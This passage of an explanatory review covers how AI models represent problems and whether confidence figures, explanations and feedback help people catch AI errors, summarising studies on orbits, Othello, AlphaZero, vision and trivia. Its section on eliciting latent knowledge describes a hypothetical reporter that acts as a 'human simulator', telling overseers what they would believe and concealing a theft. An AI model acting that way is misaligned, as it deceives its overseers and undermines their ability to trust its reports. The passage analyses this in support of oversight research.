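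One false definition described a standby part as taking over when a failure occurs, without specifying that the failure must be in the primary part. The researchers suggest that models with broad knowledge fill in such gaps without flagging them. In other cases, a model mentioned the fault in its written reasoning but accepted the definition anyway. The researchers acknowledge that people would also find some of these faults hard to spot.

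### Does a good predictor learn the rules?

In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found geometric patterns that predicted the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later found laws that explained those patterns and applied to much else. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether a model that predicts a sequence well has learned the rules that produced it.

They trained a transformer, the kind of neural network behind most language models, on ten million simulated sequences of planets' positions. Its predictions for new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then fine-tuned it, which means training it further on a small set of examples, to give the force of gravity on a planet. By Newton's law, the force between a planet and its sun is proportional to

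m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. If the model already encoded orbits in these terms, it should have needed few examples of the force.

After training on the forces at 1% of the points in our solar system's orbits, the model predicted the rest poorly. In a larger experiment, Vafa and colleagues used a program to search for the formula that best described the model's predictions. They found a different formula for each of five samples of simulated solar systems. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out distance. The same search found Newton's law every time when applied to predictions from a simple method that started from the true masses and positions.

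One objection is that a small planet's mass barely affects its orbit, so no model could work out the force from the planet's positions alone. The larger experiment allowed for this by including two known forces from each test system in the training data, which left only the distance to vary. A model trained on pairs of bodies with similar masses still produced a nonsensical formula. The model may still encode some of the right quantities that fine-tuning failed to use.

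The general method is called an inductive bias probe, because it tests which patterns a model tends to assume when it has little data. For a board game, it works like this:

1. Train a model on records of games until it predicts legal moves.
2. Give each board position a random label, 0 or 1.
3. Fine-tune the model on 100 labelled sequences of moves, then have it label other sequences.
4. Check whether sequences that lead to the same position get the same label, and whether sequences that lead to different positions tend to get different ones.
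5. Repeat many times with new random labels.

Vafa and colleagues tested a transformer trained on 20 million games of Othello, in which two players place discs on a board of 64 squares. The model chose a legal move 99.9% of the time. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike and 0.62 for telling different positions apart. An untrained version of the same network scored 0.71 and 0.84. The trained model tended to group together positions that allow the same next moves, and it didn't need to tell these apart to predict a legal move.

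Even so, training on games helped a great deal with some new tasks. When the researchers fine-tuned both versions on more data to predict which player had more discs, the version trained on games was right 95.6% of the time and the untrained version 75.4%. A representation can miss much of a game's rules and still be useful for tasks other than the one the model was trained on.

The researchers also ran a small test on three language models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model the positions in five simulated orbits, along with the force at ten of the 450 points in each orbit, and asked for the missing values without saying that the numbers were forces. Most of the estimates were poor. These models can all state Newton's law, so the experiment tested whether they would recognise when to apply it.

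A user who needs a planet's position can rely on the orbit model, at least for solar systems like those in the test. But its accuracy in predicting positions doesn't show that it can answer other questions about the same planets.

### When an unfamiliar representation is better

A model can also represent a problem differently from people because it has learned something they missed. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, became stronger than any human chess player by playing against itself, without access to human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts could still be predicted accurately from its internal activity. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that people did not already have.

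They treat a concept as a direction in the network's internal activity, which they write as a list of numbers v. From a given position, AlphaZero considers many possible continuations. The researchers compared the activity z⁺ along its preferred continuation with the activity z⁻ along a worse one, and looked for the v with the smallest total size such that

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

at every step. The concept is then at least as strongly present throughout the better line of play. They kept only concepts that a weaker, earlier version of AlphaZero could learn from examples, and that matched patterns in AlphaZero's games more closely than patterns in human games.

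Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles on the same concepts. They found AlphaZero's move in 13 of 52 puzzles (25%) before studying the solutions and in 24 of 51 (47%) afterwards. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts and got worse on two.

In one position, a grandmaster chose a natural square for his bishop. AlphaZero first moved the bishop two squares further, which provoked a pawn move that weakened the black king. Because of that pawn move, White could come out ahead several moves later by giving up a queen for a knight and a bishop, a trade players normally avoid. Without the pawn move, the same sacrifice would have lost.

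Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had no comparison group, and the puzzles before and after were different. The grandmasters may also have learned to look for surprising moves in general, although players at that level already do so routinely.

Chess players can risk trusting a strange idea because they can test it by playing on, thousands of times if necessary, but a doctor can't test a strange recommendation for one patient this way. The recommendation may reflect a real discovery, like the queen sacrifice, or a shortcut, like the tag on the horse pictures, and she can't tell which from its strangeness alone. The strangeness is still a reason to look for other evidence, such as whether the recommendation stays the same when a detail that shouldn't matter is changed.

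### Moving a model towards human judgements

Some vision models place pictures of lizards close to pictures of plants because the two have similar colours, textures and backgrounds, whereas people group lizards with other animals. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested whether making models group images more as people do would improve them.

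Researchers started with human judgements about which of three pictures is the odd one out. They adjusted one large model to imitate those judgements, used it to produce a much larger set of artificial ones, and fine-tuned several other models on that set. When the three pictures came from very different categories, the original models agreed with the majority of people 36% to 57% of the time. The fine-tuned models agreed 66% to 69% of the time, slightly more often than people agreed with one another.

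The adjusted models also did better at ordinary tasks. When they learned from only one labelled example per category, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 comparisons. It also improved on test pictures of subtypes not seen in training, and by up to 9.5 percentage points on photographs that models tend to misclassify and people do not.

These results are good evidence that human judgements contain information that helps image models, but they are not evidence that human representations are best for everything. In the tests, models sorted pictures into categories that people had invented, so a model that groups things as people do has an obvious advantage. It has no such advantage with chess positions or protein structures, because people did not decide which answers are right.

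There may also be no single human representation to copy. In an example from *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026), people who see pictures of a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart alongside a picture of a deer choose the canoe as the odd one out, because the dog and cart pictures both contain animals. A model that ignored the deer chose the dog, because the canoe and cart are both vehicles. Letting the extra picture change how the model measured similarity improved its match with people's choices by up to 15%.

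Models and people represent some things in similar ways. Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, compared vision networks with different designs, tasks and training data and found that they share a core set of features. These shared features are also the ones that best match scans of human brains. Reducing each network to fewer than ten of them had little effect on its similarity to the brain.

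### What people expect a model to get right

An unfamiliar representation can cause trouble even when the model is highly accurate, because users have to decide which tasks to give it. They usually decide by generalising from a few answers, as they would with a person. A person who can solve university-level physics problems can almost certainly do primary-school arithmetic, so a user who sees a model solve the physics problems may not check its arithmetic.

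*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) shows that a better model can give worse results when users misjudge what it can do. Suppose Model 1 can answer only arithmetic questions, while Model 2 can also answer multivariable calculus questions but not simpler single-variable ones. A user who sees that Model 1 is limited asks it 100 arithmetic questions and gets 100 right answers. The same user concludes that Model 2 can do all mathematics, asks it 100 questions of each of the three kinds, and gets 100 wrong answers out of 300.

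The researchers collected 18,972 judgements to find out how people generalise. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how a model had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people kept their original estimate. They were more likely to revise it after seeing a wrong answer than a right one.

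The researchers trained a small model to predict these revisions and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight language models. They scored the match between expectation and performance with the formula

yb + α(1 − y)(1 − b),

where b is the probability that people give to a correct answer, y is 1 if the answer is in fact correct and 0 if it is not, and α is the cost of trusting a wrong answer relative to that of rejecting a right one. They then rescaled the average to lie between 0 and 1. An α of 1 suits a user who relies on the model whenever she thinks it more likely right than wrong, and an α of 99 suits one who must be 99% sure.

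| | Relies on it above 50% | Relies on it above 99% |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight, had the best score when errors carried a small penalty and the worst when they carried a large one. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can make people overconfident. But the scores in the last column are very close. When α is 99, the score depends almost entirely on how much people doubt that the model can answer the questions it gets wrong. For all of these models, people would have put the chance of a correct answer to such questions at just over 60%. The main finding is that people are bad at foreseeing errors in any of the models, and the difference between large and small models is slight.

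The models are now old, and each participant saw only one answer before revising an estimate. Regular users see many more answers and may learn a model's weak points. But that knowledge can go out of date when the developer replaces the model with one that makes different mistakes.

### Asking a model what it has worked out

If a model represents a problem differently from people, one possible remedy is to have it translate its representation into terms people understand. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains why this is hard, using the example of an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A part of the system called the predictor forecasts what the security camera will show if the system takes certain actions, and people approve a plan if the forecast video shows the diamond in its place.

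A thief might put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera so that the video looks fine. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor would probably still have to represent the theft somewhere in its internal activity. This is what Christiano and his co-authors mean when they say that a model "knows" something that people do not.

They therefore consider training a reporter, another program that takes the predictor's internal activity as input and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People would train it on cases where they are sure of the answer. But two very different reporters would do equally well on those cases. A direct translator answers according to what the predictor represents, while a human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe and gives that answer.

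| | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond is in place | Yes | Yes |
| The camera shows the theft | No | No |
| A picture of the diamond hides the theft | No | Yes |

Only the third case separates them, and people would get it wrong. If people included it in the training data, they would label it "yes", which would reward the human simulator.

More careful labelling helps only in part. People could catch more tricks by examining each case for longer or with help from other AI systems. A reporter that simulates these better-informed people would be right more often, but it would still fail wherever they were fooled. Developers could also favour the simpler of the two reporters. This works if the predictor represents the world much as people do, because translation is then easy. If its representation is very different, translating it could be more complicated than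 imitating a person.

Christiano and his co-authors were looking for a method that would work even in the worst case, and they describe ways each of their proposals could fail. They do not show that real reporters usually become human simulators, but the concern is still practical. A hospital that trained a system to explain a diagnostic model, and scored each explanation by whether doctors agreed with it, would reward explanations that doctors find believable. If the diagnostic model had learned something the doctors did not know, or a shortcut they did not suspect, the explanation might leave it out.

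### How far people can read a model's internals

Researchers can already extract useful information from a model's internal activity. Miao and Ungar used such activity to predict how often small language models would answer correctly, and Schut and colleagues found chess concepts in it that grandmasters could learn. A common technique is to train a simple program, called a probe, to predict some fact, such as which squares on an Othello board are occupied, from a model's activity.

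A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activity, but the model may not use it. Vafa and colleagues make this point about earlier work on Othello, in which researchers had recovered the state of the board from a network's activity. Many different descriptions of a game can be recovered from the same activity, and probing doesn't show which of them the network relies on. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how their models behaved on new tasks instead.

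Explaining a model's workings completely is harder still. Vafa and colleagues add that even a good account of a large model's internal mechanisms may not reflect how the model behaves on new data. Schut and colleagues represented AlphaZero's concepts as lists of numbers, but they warn that their verbal descriptions of those concepts may be incomplete. They taught the grandmasters with examples, partly to avoid relying on such descriptions.

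A tool that turned a model's internal activity into ordinary text could produce a fluent translation that matched what a person would expect to read without accurately describing that activity. Developers could test the tool on models in which they have deliberately planted a fault, and count how often the fault appears in the text. A high score would be encouraging, but the test would only cover faults that people had thought of, and users would mostly be worried about the others.

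## Do confidence figures and explanations help people reject wrong recommendations?

Developers who cannot fully interpret a model's internal activity can still show users a confidence figure or an explanation with each recommendation. They hope users will follow the recommendation when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, which researchers call appropriate reliance. Testing whether this happens requires experiments with people.

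### Measuring appropriate reliance

In a typical experiment, participants answer questions whose answers the researchers know. A model recommends an answer to each question, and the participants make the final choice. Some see only the recommendation, while others also see a confidence figure or an explanation. The researchers calculate how often each group followed right recommendations and how often it rejected wrong ones.

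The share of a model's errors that people correct and the share of its right answers that they wrongly override mean little separately. Suppose a model is right on 85 of 100 cases, and a person reviewing its answers corrects nine of its 15 errors but wrongly overrides 12 of its right answers. The final answers are then right in 82 cases, three fewer than the model got right alone.

| | Model right | Model wrong | Total |
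|---|---|---|---|
| Person follows the model | 73 | 6 | 79 |
| Person overrides the model | 12 | 9 | 21 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

Together, the person and the model got 73 + 9 = 82 cases right. The person followed 86% of the right recommendations and rejected 60% of the wrong ones, but the model alone would have scored 85. If she would have scored 70 alone, using the model gained her 12 correct answers, even though the final answers were slightly less accurate than the model's own.

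If an explanation made her more trusting, so that she overrode only four right answers and corrected only five errors, the pair's score would rise to 86. But a researcher who counted only the errors she rejected would conclude that the explanation had done harm.

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) object to judging reliance by its outcome, as these rates do. They imagine a model that rates two loan applicants with identical records as unlikely to default. One repays and the other defaults. By the usual measure, a lender who followed the model both times relied on it appropriately once and inappropriately once, though she could not have told the applicants apart. Fok and Weld would instead judge whether she followed whichever was more likely to be right, the model or her own judgment, given what she knew. This is fairer to her, but researchers then have to estimate how well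 she and the model would each do on similar cases.

Benk and Sokol add that any such measure needs a known correct answer and a fixed set of options, which many real decisions lack, including the hiker's in their example.

### Findings up to 2024

Early experiments gave little support to the idea that seeing more of a model helps people catch its mistakes. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues had 3,800 people estimate New York apartment prices with a model's help. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some saw the model's formula.

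One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it predicted too high a price. Participants who could see the formula still gave estimates closer to that price than those who could not. The difference essentially disappeared when an on-screen note pointed out the odd layout, which suggests that the formula had distracted people from the apartment itself.

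In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) had 72 online workers predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. Workers who saw the model's confidence, which was well calibrated, switched to its answer more often when its confidence was above 80%. This was a sensible use of the figures, but their final answers were no more accurate than those of workers who didn't see them.

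Zhang and colleagues think this happened because the cases that were hard for the model were also hard for people. When the confidence figure was low, workers had good reason to doubt the model, but their own answers were usually no better. In a follow-up, people saw explanations of how much each fact contributed to the prediction, but these affected neither trust nor accuracy. Only nine people saw the explanations, so the follow-up could easily have missed a modest benefit.

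*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combines the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measures differences in Hedges' *g*, the gap between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). Neither confidence figures nor explanations made a significant difference.

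The result depended more on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues that used the same interface and equally accurate AI for different tasks.

| | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
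|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for deciding when the AI has misclassified one.

### Explanations that let people check the answer

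Fok and Weld argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer, and that most explanations fail because they don't allow this.

Their main example is a maze for which a model predicts that there is a way through. Without an explanation, the user has to trust the model or solve the maze herself. If the model draws the path, she can trace it in seconds and see whether it crosses a wall. She can then accept the good answers and work on the rest herself, so together they can be more accurate than either alone, even when the model is less accurate than she is. The check can only confirm that a way through exists, because a bad path does not prove that the maze has no good one.

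Explanations that look alike can differ greatly in how well they let readers check a recommendation. If a model gives Ulm as Albert Einstein's birthplace and highlights the supporting sentence in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can verify the answer by reading that sentence. If a model classifies a film review as positive and highlights some praise for the special effects, the reader learns why the model classified it that way but not whether the review is positive. In Fok and Weld's example, the review is negative, because the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible.

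On this view, an explanation can help with a single decision even if it is not faithful.

Fok and Weld sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments by whether the explanations let people verify the AI's recommendation. In all five tasks where they did, people working with the AI did better than either alone. The same happened in only three of the other 24 tasks, and in those three, people working with the AI also did better than either alone when they saw no explanation.

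This pattern is striking, but the results were already available when Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification. In a fair test, someone would make that judgement before seeing how participants performed.

### Puzzles and law-school questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments that show how much the task matters. In one, 27 students solved picture puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a grid. They first answered alone, then saw a model's answer, then an explanation, and could change their own answer after each.

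| | Before AI | After the model's answer | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 37.0% | 49.8% | 48.8% |
| Average confidence (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 3.61 | 3.81 |

The model's answer made students more accurate but no more confident. The explanation made them more confident but no more accurate.

Students read on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, a figure that roughly averages the test scores of two models, 87.9% and 62.5%. Cohen and colleagues analysed 206 attempts in which a student's first answer differed from the model's, and their percentages imply that the model was right in only 108 of them, or 52%. Students would have done only slightly better by always switching to the model's answer, so they do not seem to have wasted much of its advice. The clearer failure is that when the model was wrong, students gave the right answer in about 34% of cases both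 before and after reading the explanation.

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten puzzles each, chosen so that the model was right on exactly six. Students without AI scored 24.6%, and the four groups with AI scored between 53.5% and 60.5%, with no significant differences among those four. Students shown explanations in words corrected the smallest share of the model's errors (16.2%) and those shown probabilities corrected the largest (37.5%), though chance could explain that gap.

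The third experiment used logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Each of 80 students answered ten questions, and the model was again right on six.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers corrected | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| With probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| With an expert's explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
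| With the model's explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

Here the model's explanations helped a great deal, increasing both kinds of appropriate reliance. Only the students who read them beat the model's 60% accuracy, and even they left more than half of its errors uncorrected. The experiment had no group working without AI, so it does not show how much better the students did than they would have alone.

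Probabilities may have been less useful on the LSAT questions because the model often assigned very high probabilities to wrong answers. The exact percentages are uncertain because the study had only 20 students in each group and ten hand-picked questions, but a gain of 24 percentage points over showing the answer alone is too large to dismiss.

These results only partly support the verification theory. It can explain why the explanations helped with logic questions, since a student can compare a written argument with the question's wording. But Fok and Weld had classed written explanations of logic questions as not allowing verification, based on an earlier experiment from which Cohen and colleagues took their expert explanations. A puzzle explanation states a rule that a student could in principle check against the panels, but Cohen and colleagues suggest that turning words back into shapes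 takes too much effort. If so, whether an explanation helps depends on how quickly people can check the answer in practice, which researchers would have to measure.

### Trivia players with two AI teammates

Experienced players did much better in a trivia tournament reported in *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026). Nine teams, 23 players in all, first agreed on an answer to each question. They then saw answers from two AI agents, each with a confidence figure and an explanation, and gave a final answer.

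| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Team's first answer | 42.8% |
| One of the two agents, picked at random | 59.4% |
| Better of the two agents, picked with hindsight | 77.6% |
| Team's final answer | 81.7% |

The agents did better than the players, but players and agents together did better than either alone, contrary to the average pattern that Vaccaro and colleagues found. Teams switched from a right answer to an agent's wrong one in only 1.7% of the cases where they could have.

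The question writers had deliberately looked for questions that exposed different weaknesses in people and AI. Experienced players can also often recognise an answer they could not recall, which lets them check it quickly. Neither was true of the income task, where the same cases were difficult for people and the model.

Explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped teams abandon wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, the players agreed with an agent that gave its answer with 95% confidence. The other agent gave a different answer with 80% confidence but cited the question's text. The players switched to that answer, which was correct.

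The 12% figure fits the verification theory, since a player can look for the cited clue, but it is a correlation. Agents may cite clues more often on easier questions, and quotations could persuade people without helping them check anything. Gor and colleagues found that coherent reasoning was a good sign that an agent was right, but players tended to choose explanations with quotations and wording similar to the question's.

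Confidence figures were of little use for choosing between agents. When teams appeared to rely on them, the teams were right only 52.3% of the time. The agents came from different developers, so 90% from one did not mean the same as 90% from another. An agent's agreement with the team had more influence, sometimes for the worse. When one agent repeated a team's wrong answer and the other gave the right one, the team failed to adopt the right answer 64.5% of the time.

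### Learning when to distrust a model

Most experiments give people little chance to learn how a model fails. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the 74 papers analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues. The typical study gave participants 30 cases in one session, with no practice and no feedback on whether they were right. Only ten of the 74 papers included groups that received such feedback.

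When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, the estimate was positive (*g* = 0.30), although its 95% interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

A possible reason is that feedback lets people learn which explanations tend to accompany errors. Someone who has seen the apartment model fail several times on homes with many bathrooms can use its formula as a warning, even though the formula doesn't tell her the right price. However, no study in the analysis assigned feedback at random, and the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways.

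Li and Steyvers (2026) tested learning directly in *Learning to Trust*. They showed 200 people a brief animation of coloured dots, along with an AI's judgement of which colour was most common and its confidence in that judgement. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately found out if it was. The colours were equally common, so only the confidence figure could help participants decide. The AI was right half the time.

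| Confidence figures | Accuracy in first 10 trials | Accuracy in last 10 of 50 trials |
|---|---|---|
| Undistorted | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People who saw inflated confidence figures learned to demand higher ones before accepting an answer, and they ended up as accurate as people who saw undistorted figures. A user with labelled cases can make the same correction by setting a stricter threshold. Reversed figures, where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, were much harder to adjust to. In that group, 44% of participants still scored 60% or less over the last 20 trials, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

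The conditions were unusually good for learning. Feedback was immediate, the pattern never changed, and someone who used the figures perfectly would have been right 97% of the time. By contrast, a doctor who rejects a model's diagnosis may wait months to find out whether she was right, and the developer may have replaced the model by then.

People seem to learn much less from experience without feedback. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) showed 15 predictions about skin lesions to 418 people in the UK. Each prediction came with a reliability score and a highlighted image, but not the correct diagnosis. The match between people's trust and the model's performance did not steadily improve over the 15 cases. Only one of the introductions tested, which warned that slightly rotating or blurring a picture could change the prediction, reliably affected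 case-by-case trust calibration. The study measured ratings of trust, so it does not show whether people would have rejected more wrong predictions.

The confidence figures that best teach users may differ from those that best support a decision. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged how likely it was that white blood cells in pictures were cancerous. During practice, they saw the output of a model that was right 94% of the time. Those who saw its original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy, later became better calibrated when judging without it. Those who saw corrected probabilities did not, perhaps because most of these were close to 0% or 100% and gave novices no reason to doubt their own extreme guesses. Someone deciding whether to override the model would still need the corrected probabilities.

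### What may not carry over to professionals

Most of these participants were students or online workers with no training in the task. Untrained people know little that would help them catch a mistake, so their results may understate what a professional could do. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant effect of participant type, and some of their studies included doctors.

Results from medicine are mixed. Fok and Weld's list includes an experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues on choosing treatments for sepsis, where explanations showed which facts had most influenced the AI's recommendation. The person and the AI together did not outperform both the person alone and the AI alone. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study by Agarwal and colleagues as evidence that AI predictions may not improve the work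 of expert radiologists. In the experiment that Hatherley and colleagues cite, explanations made radiologists more likely to overrule wrong predictions. To know whether patients would benefit, a hospital would also need to know how many correct predictions the radiologists overruled.

The Swedish breast-screening trial is better evidence about practice. But no group in it relied on the software alone, so it does not show that radiologists improved on the software's judgements or rejected its errors.

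Short experiments probably understate how well people can do with practice. Accuracy rose by at least 24 points over 50 trials in every group that Li and Steyvers tested. Over the tournament, the trivia teams went from choosing the right agent in 27% of disagreements to choosing it in 75%.

Cohen and colleagues picked questions that the model got wrong 40% of the time, and the AI in the dot experiment was wrong half the time, so participants had plenty of errors to learn from. If a model is wrong in only 2% of cases, a user may have stopped looking for errors before she sees one. People may therefore be worse at catching the errors of a better model, even if they work with it for years. The language models in these experiments are also all more than a year old, and the errors of newer ones may be harder to spot.

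### When the model is much better than the person

A reviewer has less room for mistakes of her own as the model improves. Suppose the model is right on 990 of 1,000 cases, and she corrects six of its ten errors. She must override fewer than six of the 990 right answers, or about 0.6%, to improve on the model's accuracy. The reviewer in the first example overrode 14% of the right answers.

Kong and colleagues work out how much a person could add at best. In their theory, each party has evidence of a certain strength, τ, and someone who relied only on that evidence would be right with probability Φ(√(τ/2)). Here Φ is the standard normal distribution function, which turns a score into a probability. If the person and the AI have no evidence in common, their combined accuracy is

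Φ((τ_H + βτ_A) / √(2(τ_H + β²τ_A))),

where τ_H is the strength of the person's evidence, τ_A is that of the AI's, and β is the weight she gives the AI. The ideal weight is 1. Kong and colleagues estimated the actual weight from data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8b. It was about 0.285.

The table applies the formula to a person who is right 70% of the time alone.

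| AI alone | Together, ideal weight | Together, weight of 0.285 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 83.9% | 79.6% |
| 95% | 95.8% | 93.2% |

With the stronger AI, even perfect use of the person's evidence would add less than one point to accuracy, and typical use would lower accuracy by almost two. If the AI already has all the person's evidence, she can add nothing. Consistent with this, AI help raised people's accuracy by 21 points, but GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than people working with it. Kong and colleagues estimate that better-calibrated trust would recover about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with the weaker model.

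People can also be misled when they and a model rely on the same evidence. If a radiologist and a model both respond to the same shadow on an X-ray, she learns little from the model's agreement, but she may treat it as an independent second opinion. Kong and colleagues show that when much of the evidence is shared and a person counts it twice, a more capable AI can make that person less accurate.

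The theory leaves out verification. A person can check a model's path through a maze by tracing it, without weighing it against her own guess, so she can catch errors even if she would rarely solve such a maze herself. She can also improve accuracy if she knows something the model doesn't, like the doctor who has heard that the toxic factory has closed. If she has neither a quick check nor extra knowledge, and the model is much more accurate than she is, having her review every case will probably make the results less accurate, though that may be acceptable if the errors she stops are the most harmful ones.

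### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies tested professionals using a strong current model while varying verification and feedback separately. An experiment could do this by having pharmacists review a model's recommended doses for past cases in which a panel has since established the right dose.

Researchers would first measure how easily pharmacists can check each explanation. They would give a separate group of pharmacists a mix of right and wrong doses with explanations, and record how quickly and accurately the pharmacists identified the wrong ones. In the main experiment, the researchers would randomly assign pharmacists to see the dose alone, the dose with a confidence figure, the dose with an easily checked explanation such as a line-by-line calculation, or the dose with a list of influential facts. Half of each group would learn the right answer after every case.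 Another group would work without the model, and the researchers would score the model alone on the same cases.

The experiment should keep the model's natural error rate, so it needs many cases. Each group needs about 97 model errors to give the experiment an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 60% in the share of errors that pharmacists correct. If the model is wrong in 5% of cases, the pharmacists in each group must review a total of about 1,940 cases, and somewhat more because decisions by the same pharmacist tend to be similar.

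If Fok and Weld are right, the calculation would help from the first day, with or without feedback, but the list of facts would not. If feedback matters as Berger and colleagues suspect, the list would begin to help in later cases, but only for pharmacists who were told the right answers. The researchers could then replace the model with one that makes different errors, to see whether pharmacists notice or keep applying what they learned about the old one. If the model alone still made the fewest harmful errors in every comparison, the hospital would have good reason to have pharmacists review only the cases that a separate check flags, instead of every dose.
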